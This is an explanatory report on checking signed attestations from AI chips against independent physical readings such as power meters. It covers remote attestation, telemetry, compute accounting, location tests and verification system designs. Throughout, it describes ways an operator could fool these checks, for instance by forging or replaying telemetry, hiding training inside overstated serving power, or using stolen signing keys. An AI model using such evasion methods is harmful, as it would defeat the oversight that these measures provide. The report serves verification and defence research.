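# Checking digital attestations of AI computing against independent physical measurements

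## Why a verifier would compare chip reports with physical readings

Monitoring AI computing means checking what the owners of large collections of AI chips do with them. A verifier can use digital reports that the chips produce about themselves, and physical readings, such as electricity use, from instruments that the owner does not control. Suppose a company declares that one of its clusters only serves a finished chatbot to customers. When challenged, each chip in the cluster returns a signed report that lists approved software, which fits the declaration. But the power meter that the verifier installed shows the cluster drawing a third more power than that work should need.

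The extra electricity use may have a harmless cause, such as customers sending longer questions than usual or the cooling working harder on a hot day. It may also come from a job the company did not declare, such as training a new model. Neither the signed reports nor the meter can show which explanation is correct, because approved software can run undeclared work and the meter does not record which program used the electricity.

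The company in this example is the *operator*, the monitored party that runs the chips (some papers say "prover"). The *verifier* checks the operator's claims and could be a government, an international agency or a private auditor. A *declaration* is the operator's statement of what its chips ran, where and how much. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* why rival states might want such checks: a government may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot tell whether others keep to the same limit. A domestic regulator could use much the same methods. The subject is new, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from single chips or simulated sites.

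### The work that AI chips do

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers. In *training*, a program repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model does well on its training data. In *inference*, the finished model computes an answer from a user's input, and the numbers don't change. Both run on *accelerators*, chips that do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the same GPU can be used for training at one time and inference at another, so counting the chips doesn't show which they are being used for.

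The usual unit of work is the *floating-point operation*, one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. *Utilisation* is the number of operations the chips performed as a fraction of the most they could have performed in the same time. If N chips can each perform at most F operations a second, and together they perform C operations in t seconds, their utilisation is C / (N × F × t). It is normally well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. They often wait more during inference than during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 40% for training and 20% for inference as example figures, but cautions that real production numbers are mostly not public.

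A set of 1,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second (a round number, for illustration) could do at most about 8.6 × 10^22 operations a day. If the operator declared only serving at 20% utilisation, that would account for 1.7 × 10^22 operations. If the chips actually ran at 40%, the declaration would leave out another 1.7 × 10^22 operations a day. No outside instrument counts operations directly, so the verifier has to estimate them from something that tends to rise with them, such as power. The estimate is loose because chips also use energy to move data.

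### Remote attestation, step by step

*Remote attestation* is a procedure by which a device gives a distant party evidence of what it is and what software it has loaded. The resulting *attestation* is a report signed with a key held in hardware. Designs differ in their details, but the usual sequence is this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, in a place where the operator should be unable to read or overwrite it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
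2. As the chip starts, it computes a hash of each piece of firmware, the low-level software that controls it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Security engineers call these fingerprints "measurements", although they involve no physical quantity.
3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, a random number known as a nonce.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the nonce together. Since the nonce is new, the operator cannot pass off an old report from a day when the software was in order.
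5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, checks that certificate against the one that vouches for it, and continues up the chain to a root certificate that it already trusts, usually the manufacturer's. It then compares the hashes with reference values for approved firmware.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, sells chips that support attestation. Its Fleet Intelligence service, which NVIDIA (2026) introduced in a May post, combines attestation with ordinary fleet monitoring. According to a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, the service checks firmware against manifests of approved versions and relies on NVIDIA's root certificates. A verifier who uses it therefore has to trust NVIDIA, which might not suit a government wary of American suppliers.

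If every step succeeds, the verifier has good evidence that a chip with a certain key had certain firmware loaded when the challenge arrived. This evidence doesn't show what happened between challenges or how much work the chip did. To cover the gaps between challenges, Baker and colleagues suggest methods such as issuing challenges at random times and using an external electricity meter as evidence that the chip kept running. They also sketch more ambitious attestations, in which trusted system software would log the code and data used to produce a given model and sign a certificate confirming them. Developers have built a limited version of this. All of these methods depend on the chip's security features, which have a mixed record against attack.

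Fleet Intelligence also collects *on-chip telemetry*, readings such as power, temperature and utilisation that the chip reports through software. These readings are often accurate, but they reach the verifier through the operator's own chips and machines. A verifier trying to catch a dishonest operator should therefore treat them as digital reports, even though they describe physical quantities.

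### Instruments outside the chip

An *off-chip sensor* is an instrument, controlled by the verifier, that measures a physical quantity from outside the chip. The most familiar is the facility meter, which records the electricity entering a building or hall. Its reading combines the accelerators' consumption with that of everything else on the site, including network switches and cooling pumps.

A current probe sits much closer, on the supply line of one server or one chip. Current times voltage gives power, and a fast probe also captures how the load changes over time, such as the regular dips when the chips in a training run pause to exchange results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from this kind of equipment, which the firm Amodo Design supplied along with a single NVIDIA H200 accelerator.

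A thermal camera records heat, but its readings lag behind the computation because metal takes time to warm and cool. An antenna picks up the electromagnetic emissions of circuits as they switch and needs no contact with the wiring.

Sensors closer to the chips give more precise estimates but cost more. Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error may require one device per chip, or millions across the industry, while one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Operators also worry that a sensor might also be used for spying, so both sides would need to vet the design.

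A *network tap* is a device that records the data passing between chips or out of a cluster, or stores a fingerprint of that data that the verifier can check later. Baker and colleagues put the traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second per tap and the traffic between individual chips at terabytes a second. Even the lower rate would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passes.

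*Re-execution* means running a sample of the declared work again on hardware the verifier trusts. The verifier learns whether the work produces the declared result, at least approximately, and how much computing it takes. A matching result is strong evidence but not quite proof, because an operator might construct a false record that still reproduces when the work is run again. Baker and colleagues would add tests to rule out such records, but they do not claim to know which tests would be enough.

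### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into checking that the *declared* uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no *undeclared* uses. If both checks succeed, all large-scale use complies.

To check declared use, a verifier asks whether the operator did what it declared and whether that was allowed. An honest declaration can still describe a breach, such as releasing a model without a required safety test. Undeclared use can occur in a cluster the verifier knows about or in one the operator never disclosed.

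Attestation mainly helps a verifier check the uses of computing that an operator has declared. A signed report describes a particular device, its firmware and, in more ambitious schemes, a model and the data it was trained on, so it can support an item on the operator's list. Showing that the list is complete is harder, because an operator can hide a job by withholding its report. Baker and colleagues propose remedies, such as a protected counter of all the certificates a chip has ever issued, which would reveal whether any were missing. But the counter is only as reliable as the chip that holds it, and the verifier does not yet know whether that chip can be trusted.

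Physical measurements mainly help detect undeclared uses. A current probe's reading includes all the work on that supply line, whether or not the operator declared it, though it does not identify the model a chip ran or the data that went into it, and quite different programs can draw similar power. Verifiers can use such readings for *compute accounting*, which means adding up the declared work and checking whether it matches all the work that the hardware could have done, or that measurements indicate it did. Baker and colleagues list several warning signs: declared jobs that seem needlessly slow, chips that use more power than those jobs require, and detailed physical patterns that differ from the expected ones.

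The accounting only works if the verifier knows how much power the declared work should use. Otherwise an operator could overstate the power needed to serve its chatbot and hide a training run in the difference. The verifier therefore needs to re-execute a sample of the serving work, scale up its power use to the whole cluster, and subtract the result from the meter reading. Attestation of which chips and firmware are present also helps, since power consumption depends on both. If the remainder exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, the verifier has a *discrepancy* to investigate.

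A verifier also has reason to want both kinds of evidence because an operator that plans to cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues point out that the overall chance of detection is therefore roughly the chance on that route. For example, if a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 10% of undeclared jobs, an operator who knows this would leave its jobs undeclared. The detection rate would then be about 10%, and better attestation of declared jobs would not raise it.

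Power readings can also cast doubt on the description of a declared job, if a cluster that supposedly serves customers shows the load pattern of a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses software that classifies work from power draw and similar measures, but notes that in the earlier successes the operator was not trying to fool it. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to uses on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, partly because smaller jobs could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Comparing reports with readings at a known site will not reveal a secret one, which requires other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards.

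### The legal position in December 2026

No law or agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require comparing attestations with physical measurements of AI computing. This conclusion is more certain for the American and Malaysian measures described below than for European, British, Chinese or United Nations rules, each of which would need a separate check.

The newest American rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Total processing performance is an official score for how fast chips can run, so the rule applies to the capacity provided, whatever the customer does with it. Compliance depends largely on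 paperwork. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the records of customer checks that exporters must obtain, and their duty to resolve the matter if a data centre will not supply enough information.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the bill had won the last approval it needed to join the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March 2026 committee text, which permits mechanisms ranging from software to periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, reads the text as requiring only one mechanism.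 If so, the department could choose either a digital check or a physical one and never compare the two. Either check would aim to find out whether a chip had been diverted, and would not verify the work the chip does.

NVIDIA has voluntarily gone somewhat further. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, and it will inspect sites in person after delivery. This pairs digital reports with a physical check, but it is a supplier's requirement, not a law, and it covers the identity and location of chips.

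Malaysia's plans come closest to this comparison. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that data centres will have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use, under a bill the government expects to bring to parliament in 2027. If a site imported thousands of chips but used too little power to run them, regulators might suspect that the chips had gone elsewhere.

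Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* finds merit in checking chips against power use but questions the method's precision. NVIDIA's H200 SXM accelerator is rated at 700 watts and its B200 SXM at 1,000 watts, so a chip load of 7 megawatts could mean 10,000 H200s or 7,000 B200s at full rating, or more of either at part load. Other equipment and installation delays make the estimate even less precise. The article concludes that reliable checks would require physical inventories or tracking of individual processors. One could add that operators would disclose the electricity figures themselves, so a verifier would still want its own meter.

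President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Its independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed on dates for hiring an external auditor and for a first meeting of board committees. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these and the other milestones, none of which concerns how much computing the companies do or how outsiders would measure it.

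## What specifications and security research show about attestations

Today's AI chips offer attestations as part of *confidential computing*, a set of security features for customers who process private data on someone else's machines. The chip keeps the customer's code and data in an isolated area, called a *trusted execution environment*, which the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Before sending any data, the customer asks for an attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and the isolation is on.

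Isolating part of a machine protects a cloud customer's work from the company that holds the machine. An operator under an AI agreement may both hold the machine and own the code in the isolated area, so the same isolation would hide its work from the verifier. For the verifier to learn about that work, the operator would need to run agreed reporting software, and the verifier would need an attestation that this software is present.

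The table lists claims that a verifier might want to base on attestations from current chips.

| Claim | Can an attestation support it today? | What the verifier must assume or still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The device is a genuine chip of a stated model | Yes | Nobody has extracted the signing key, and the manufacturer issues certificates honestly |
| The chip has an approved firmware version | Yes, at the time of the challenge | The manufacturer's reference values are right, and the approved firmware has no flaw that an attacker can use |
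| The server loaded a given driver, operating system or program at launch | Partly, through a second report from the main processor | That processor's key is safe too, and the verifier knows which fingerprint to expect |
| A log of past work is authentic | Only in a limited form | The logging software recorded everything, and the operator handed over every log |
| No other chips are running | No | A complete inventory from another source |
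| The loaded code did only what the operator declared | No | A review of everything the code is able to do, and evidence of what it was given to do |
| The chips did a stated amount of work in total | No | A counter the verifier can trust, or an outside measurement |
| The chip is in a stated place | Not reliably | Timed replies to trusted servers, and a signing key that nobody has copied |

### The chip and its firmware

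According to NVIDIA, attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) worked out how the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, does this. NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each chip during manufacture, and this key certifies a second key, which signs the attestation reports. A checking program on the server collects a chain of five certificates linking the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The program replaces the root certificate supplied by the driver (the server's software for controlling the GPU) with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also checks with NVIDIA that every certificate is still valid.

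The program then requests the signed report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. The program compares each record with NVIDIA's reference value.

In this arrangement, the checking program runs on the operator's own server. An outside verifier would do better to choose the nonce itself and examine the evidence on its own computer. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a tool that should allow this, because it can collect the evidence and check it in separate steps.

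NVIDIA's chips also only start firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which is called *secure boot*. Gu and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because signed firmware can still contain flaws and NVIDIA may have withdrawn it since signing it. The attestation lets a verifier see the firmware version and reject an old one. But attestation is easier to undermine in one respect. It needs a private key that stays secret for as long as the chip is in use, whereas secure boot only needs a public key that nobody can overwrite (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*).

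NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every statement in the signed result that a user receives after these checks. They include the GPU's model and unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce matched, and whether secure boot and the debugging functions were on. None of them covers the number of operations the chip has performed, the power it has used or its location. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure and claims for a single GPU of the newer Blackwell generation.

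The verifier has to trust NVIDIA for more than the root certificate. NVIDIA also stores the reference values, and its cloud service compares them with the evidence and signs the verdict, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains. The verifier can make the comparison itself, but it still needs NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. Independent review is also difficult. Gu and colleagues could modify and observe only one open-source component, and had to infer much of the rest. NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations differ on which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report, though Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to users.

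### The code loaded at launch

The GPU's report doesn't cover all the software involved in an AI computation. In a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified driver and being surprised that attestation still passed. The reply explained that the GPU signs hashes of the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver itself. The driver, the operating system and much of the AI program run on the central processing unit (CPU), the server's main processor, so evidence about them has to come from the CPU.

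*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that NVIDIA's confidential computing requires an Intel or AMD CPU that can isolate a *virtual machine*, a software-defined computer that may share the physical one with others. The CPU attests to this virtual machine. On Google Cloud, the evidence can cover the firmware, the program that starts the operating system, and the core of the operating system, depending on the type of CPU. On Intel CPUs, customers can add the fingerprints of their own programs. Without that addition, a verifier may learn which system started but not which AI program it then ran.

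The verifier also has to combine the two reports and check that they describe the same machine. Intel describes a design with two independent checking services, one run by Intel for the CPU and one by NVIDIA for the GPU. A common format for the combined result is still in draft. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026), published in May, gives a version for machines in Microsoft's cloud.

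Sources disagree about whether confidential computing works across more than one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility review from April 2026, states that it does not yet support work spread over several GPUs. Gu and colleagues found the same for the Hopper release they studied. But in August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur had already described modes in which one protected virtual machine uses up to eight GPUs. Data passing between those GPUs is unencrypted on Hopper and encrypted on Blackwell. The review's premise therefore seems out of date. Its conclusion that these features suit small, bounded checks better than full training runs still looks right, since a large run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs.

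### Signed logs of past work

To learn what work follows a launch, a verifier would need attested software that keeps a log. The certificates that Baker and colleagues propose could cover a model's outputs as well as its training. They could confirm, for instance, that a particular model generated a piece of text from a particular input. Another scheme, which Ruiloba Portilla summarises, has the chip hash and sign a model's weights at random intervals during training. If the operator later presents a finished model, an inspector can use the log to identify the chips that trained it, and can check the log by repeating parts of the training.

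A valid signature on such a log shows that the chip with that key signed the entries and that nobody has changed them since. The accuracy of the entries depends on the software that wrote them, so the verifier also needs the launch attestation. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the firmware to certify workloads this way is lacking, and that the extra computing could be too expensive at scale.

### Why other chips, undeclared work and total use stay out of reach

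An attestation describes only the chip that signed it. If a verifier challenges 1,000 declared GPUs and receives 1,000 correct reports, another 500 undeclared GPUs could still be running in the next hall. NVIDIA's list of claims includes an optional entry for a GPU's connections to the switches that link it to its neighbours. This entry might help show that a group of GPUs belongs together, but it cannot rule out a separate group elsewhere.

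Baker and colleagues consider chips that would refuse to run forbidden work. A hidden cluster of such chips would be little use to a cheating operator, but the chips would have to resist years of tampering by their owner, which remains a major technical problem. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras.

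A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it was used for. General-purpose AI software libraries can both train and run models, so an operator could load the approved library and then give it an undeclared job. The verifier can reduce this problem by approving only a narrow program, such as one that loads a single named model and answers questions with it, which would make the attestation much more informative. Someone would still have to review the program's code for hidden functions, and an attacker who found a flaw might change the program's behaviour after launch, when its hash was already in the report.

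A GPU that sat idle all day and one that ran at full load could also give identical answers to every challenge. Confidential computing may reduce what a verifier can learn. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because outsiders could use them to infer what the chip is doing. This protects a customer's secrets but removes readings an inspector might want. The setting would not affect a current probe on the supply line.

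### Failures without cheating

An attestation can also fail when the operator has done nothing wrong. Some Hopper GPUs have had a memory repair that permanently switches off a faulty channel. NVIDIA warns that the repair changes the hashes in the chip's report, and that some older drivers treat the result as a mismatch. A newer driver fixes this. Google Cloud lists another known fault, in which one record fails to match until the user fully stops and restarts the virtual machine.

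A verifier that treated each of these failures as a violation would raise false alarms, but an operator with something to hide could blame a real mismatch on a known fault. It would help to agree in advance on a list of known faults and a test for each, such as updating the driver and repeating the challenge. If the mismatch remained after the test, the known fault would no longer explain it.

### Why on-chip telemetry is weaker evidence

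A chip's telemetry shows how hard it is working. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, which NVIDIA GPUs provide through a standard software library. A classifier trained on these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The result depends on the readings being genuine.

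Whether readings from a chip's counters are genuine depends on who controls the software that collects them. Rahman and Tajdari consider cheating by customers who rent GPUs and by operators that own them. A customer controls only their own programs, so the cloud company can read the counters through software the customer cannot change. An operator controls all of that software, so it could make up readings or replay a recording from a day when the chips did only permitted work. Approved firmware on the GPU would not prevent this, because the falsification can happen after the reading has left the chip. Ordinary readings also lack the signature and nonce that would expose such a substitution in an attestation.

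Rahman and Tajdari conclude that three protections are necessary:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program must get the readings from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected area of the GPU's firmware. Otherwise the operator's software can return forged values.
- **An authenticated channel.** The readings must carry a signature from a key held in hardware, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier. They must also be tied to a fresh nonce, which prevents the operator from sending old readings again.
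- **An attested monitor.** The verifier needs evidence that the operator has not replaced the monitoring program with one that, for example, classifies everything as inference. The evidence must cover the classifier's internal numbers as well as its code.

The researchers assumed these protections and did not build them. They end by asking whether engineers can make hardware that provides them. With all three, telemetry would in effect become a kind of attestation, and it would also depend on a secret key.

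*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes tests that use neither the manufacturer's readings nor its protected areas. The GPU solves timed cryptographic puzzles, and its timing and memory behaviour provide evidence of whether it is busy with large-scale work. This avoids relying on a number reported by the operator. However, the tests take up some of the GPU's time, and the study leaves open how to extend them without disturbing legitimate work.

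### Stolen signing keys

In 2025, university researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can obtain keys that sign attestations, and so forge reports that pass the usual checks. Intel acknowledges that such attacks can reach its attestation keys, but considers them outside the protection that its memory encryption offers. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025) when researchers extended the work to newer processors that October. In a notice published the same day, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no fix because it also considers physical attacks out of scope.

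NVIDIA's position is similar in principle. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing two months before those notices, list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and exclude "sophisticated" ones. One consequence, Gu and colleagues report, is that NVIDIA does not encrypt the memory inside the GPU's package, because it considers it highly impractical for an attacker to open the package and probe the connections there.

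These limits may be acceptable to a cloud customer, because a large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff attacked customers' machines. In treaty verification, the likely attacker owns the building, has the chips for years, and may have help from a government laboratory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

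The Intel and AMD notices concern CPUs and do not show that anyone has extracted the signing key of an NVIDIA GPU. But NVIDIA's design relies on the CPU to protect the software that communicates with the GPU. If an operator could forge the CPU's report, the verifier could no longer trust claims about the loaded code, even if the GPU's report were genuine.

A manufacturer can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only once it knows about the theft. Until then, a forged report can look valid, and asking for more reports signed with the same key would not help. A power meter could still expose the undeclared work, because its reading doesn't depend on the key. Inspectors could also make key theft harder by using seals and cameras that show whether anyone has opened a server.

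### Attested location

A chip can provide evidence of its location by answering a challenge quickly. A trusted server sends a nonce, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 × t / 2 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back.

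Suppose a server in Singapore sends a challenge to a chip and gets a signed reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip that signed the reply is within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least about 25 milliseconds. It doesn't rule out Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres away. To rule that out, the server would have to receive the reply in under 2 milliseconds, including the time the chip needs to sign.

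Real networks are slower than this. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and equipment along the route adds delay. A chip that really is in Singapore might therefore take 30 milliseconds to answer on a congested line, which is too slow to rule out that it is in Shanghai. The test can confirm that a chip is near the server, but it reveals very little when the reply is slow. Sending challenges from several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance implied by each reply time.

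The test locates the signing key rather than the chip, so if an operator has copied the key, another device close to the server can answer while the chip is somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting this key as the main security issue. It suggests that the function could go into new chips or into a second processor attached to existing ones. One attraction for operators is that the method may reveal only a chip's general area.

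Ruiloba Portilla reports that no reliable method yet exists for locating a chip after export. Besides measuring signal delay, researchers have proposed having chips attest to one another, or giving them computing tasks that they could finish in time only if they were close together, but none of these ideas is mature. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* suggests that its timed puzzles might help expose a false location, but does not test this.

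The March text of the Chip Security Act, which Congress had still not passed in early December 2026, would allow delay-based attestation but not require it. If the Commerce Department chose that method, it would need trusted servers close enough to borders to tell neighbouring countries apart. Singapore, for example, is only about 25 kilometres from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, and light makes the round trip in less than a fifth of a millisecond.

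## Design studies that join declarations, attestations and sensors

Neither attestations nor physical measurements are enough on their own, so researchers have designed systems in which one kind of evidence makes up for the weakness of another. Some of the parts are already on sale, but nobody appears to have built a complete system, so the cost and accuracy figures are mostly estimates.

### Six layers of verification

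The broadest design comes from Baker and colleagues, who drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Their working paper has not yet gone through formal peer review. It describes six "layers" of verification:

- security features inside the AI chips, including attestation
- network taps
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
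- interviews with the operator's staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

A complete version of any one layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, but it needs more equipment than its name suggests. The sensor layer, for example, also includes re-execution of declared work, separate chips for safety tests, and a system for tracking AI chips from manufacture to destruction.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but two of them could share a weakness. The verifier needs computers it trusts to analyse the data from the taps and the sensors. If the same computers do both jobs, a flaw in them could undermine both layers at once.

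Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work could start soonest because they need no new technology. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. An operator that wanted to tamper with a sensor would also need helpers, any of whom might reveal it. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

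### Compute accounting as a procedure

For the sensor layer, Baker and colleagues work out how compute accounting could proceed in practice:

1. The operator declares its jobs and keeps the records needed to repeat them, including the code, the data and *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training.
2. The verifier re-executes random samples on a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that it supplies and guards. For a training job, it starts from one checkpoint and sees whether it arrives at approximately the next one. For inference, it runs the model again on a random sample of inputs.
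3. The verifier works out how many operations the declared jobs needed in total, and predicts how much chip time or power they should have taken.
4. It compares the prediction with readings from its own meters, for example on the power supply of each server, and investigates any discrepancy.

The prediction is the hardest part because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill. Baker and colleagues offer three ways to address this problem.

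The simplest approach is to count *chip-hours*, the number of active chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The meter only has to show which chips were active. The declared jobs account for W / (F × u) chip-hours, where W is the number of operations they needed, F is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform in an hour, and u is the utilisation the verifier assumes.

Suppose 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. An honest operator uses them all month for one declared training job at 40% utilisation, which comes to about 1.04 × 10^24 operations. If the verifier assumes that a competent operator would reach 50%, the job accounts for only about 580,000 chip-hours, and the other 140,000, about a fifth of the total, look like hidden work. Underestimating utilisation is worse for the verifier. If it assumes 40% and the operator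 has secretly learned to reach 50%, the operator can finish the job early, use 140,000 chip-hours for something else, and still submit a declaration that matches the verifier's estimate.

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high utilisation, because this leaves an operator less room to cheat. To avoid accusing honest operators, they suggest basing the figure on what operators can achieve in practice and helping less efficient ones reach it, perhaps with compensation. This might work for training, where utilisation of about 50% is already common. It is harder for inference, because a company may legitimately leave chips partly idle to answer customers quickly.

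A second approach estimates the number of operations from power. If P(t) is the power at time t and e(t) is the number of operations the chip performs per joule, the total number of operations is the integral of P(t) × e(t) over time. But e(t) changes with the number format, the amount of data the chip moves, its clock speed and its temperature. Weather can matter too. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Because the energy per operation varies, some work could stay hidden even if the power reading is exact, but the maximum amount of hidden work can be calculated.

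The power method is harder to apply to training than to inference. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, so they perform more operations than the job requires. Inference normally involves no such repetition. For training, the verifier would have to agree a limit on the repetition with the operator.

The third approach compares the detailed pattern of power or network traffic with the pattern the declared job should produce. The verifier would get the expected pattern by running the job on similar chips in its trusted cluster. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a version of this on a single chip. Baker and colleagues leave open whether an operator could imitate the right pattern while using fewer chip-hours than it declared. They suggest combining pattern checks with the chip-hour count, because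 an operator that secretly found a more efficient method might also change the pattern.

An operator could still try to defeat all three approaches by overstating how much computing its declared work needed. Re-execution catches some exaggeration, and the verifier can also look for duplicate jobs and code with needless calculations. Baker and colleagues consider needless calculations the hardest of these to detect.

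The verifier also has to trust its trusted cluster. This is difficult if the cluster needs the same type of chip as the operator uses, because the manufacturer might be on the operator's side and have built in hidden functions. As a check, the verifier could have the code converted to run on hardware from its own suppliers, or simulate small parts of the computation. One expert told Baker and colleagues that simulating an AI chip costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using a real one.

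### A chip registry and two ways of recognising work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also relies on chip-hours. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks some of the entries by running the work again, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A power meter can be used to roughly check such a registry. A thousand chips rated at 700 watts each should draw at most about 700 kilowatts. If the registry lists half of the chips as idle all week but all thousand together draw close to that maximum, it is probably wrong.

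The verifier could also try to recognise the type of work from power and similar signals, using examples obtained in one of two ways. It can record training and inference on its own chips and use the recordings to train a classifier. This requires nothing from the operator, but the classifier may fail on equipment and programs that differ from those it learned on. Alternatively, the operator can give inspectors temporary access to its code, so that they can record permitted work on site and label it correctly. The verifier can then investigate anything that does not resemble the recordings. It needs no examples of forbidden work, but it does need new recordings whenever the operator changes its software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects recognition from such signals to be difficult when a state is trying to deceive the verifier, but more feasible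 with temporary access to the code.

The paper describes one physical restriction as especially promising. Engineers would connect a group of, say, 128 chips to one another with fast links but give the group only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the far larger updates that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to check and monitor the cables but would not need to see any code.

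### A system for rivals that do not trust each other's chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya disagrees that totals are enough and wants evidence of every individual computation. The total number of operations, or the split between training and inference, would not show whether an operator had used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The working draft assumes that the operator and the verifier are rival states, each colluding with its own chip companies.

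The system depends on *commitments*. A commitment is a hash that someone hands over in advance, so that they cannot change the underlying data later without the hash giving them away. The process has four stages:

1. The operator's chips sit in a closed group that can communicate with the outside only through network taps. The taps hash all the data that passes and send the hashes to the verifier.
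2. The operator receives a copy of everything the taps send. It calculates the same hashes itself, to confirm that the taps are not leaking anything else. It also stores the data and a list explaining what the data represents.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an auditing room on its own site.
4. Three small clusters in this room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, separately repeat the computation and check it against the rules. They release a result only if they agree.

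Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks give the verifier a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether the operator has a thousand chips or a million. The formula assumes that checking a false record always reveals it as false, which nobody has shown in practice.

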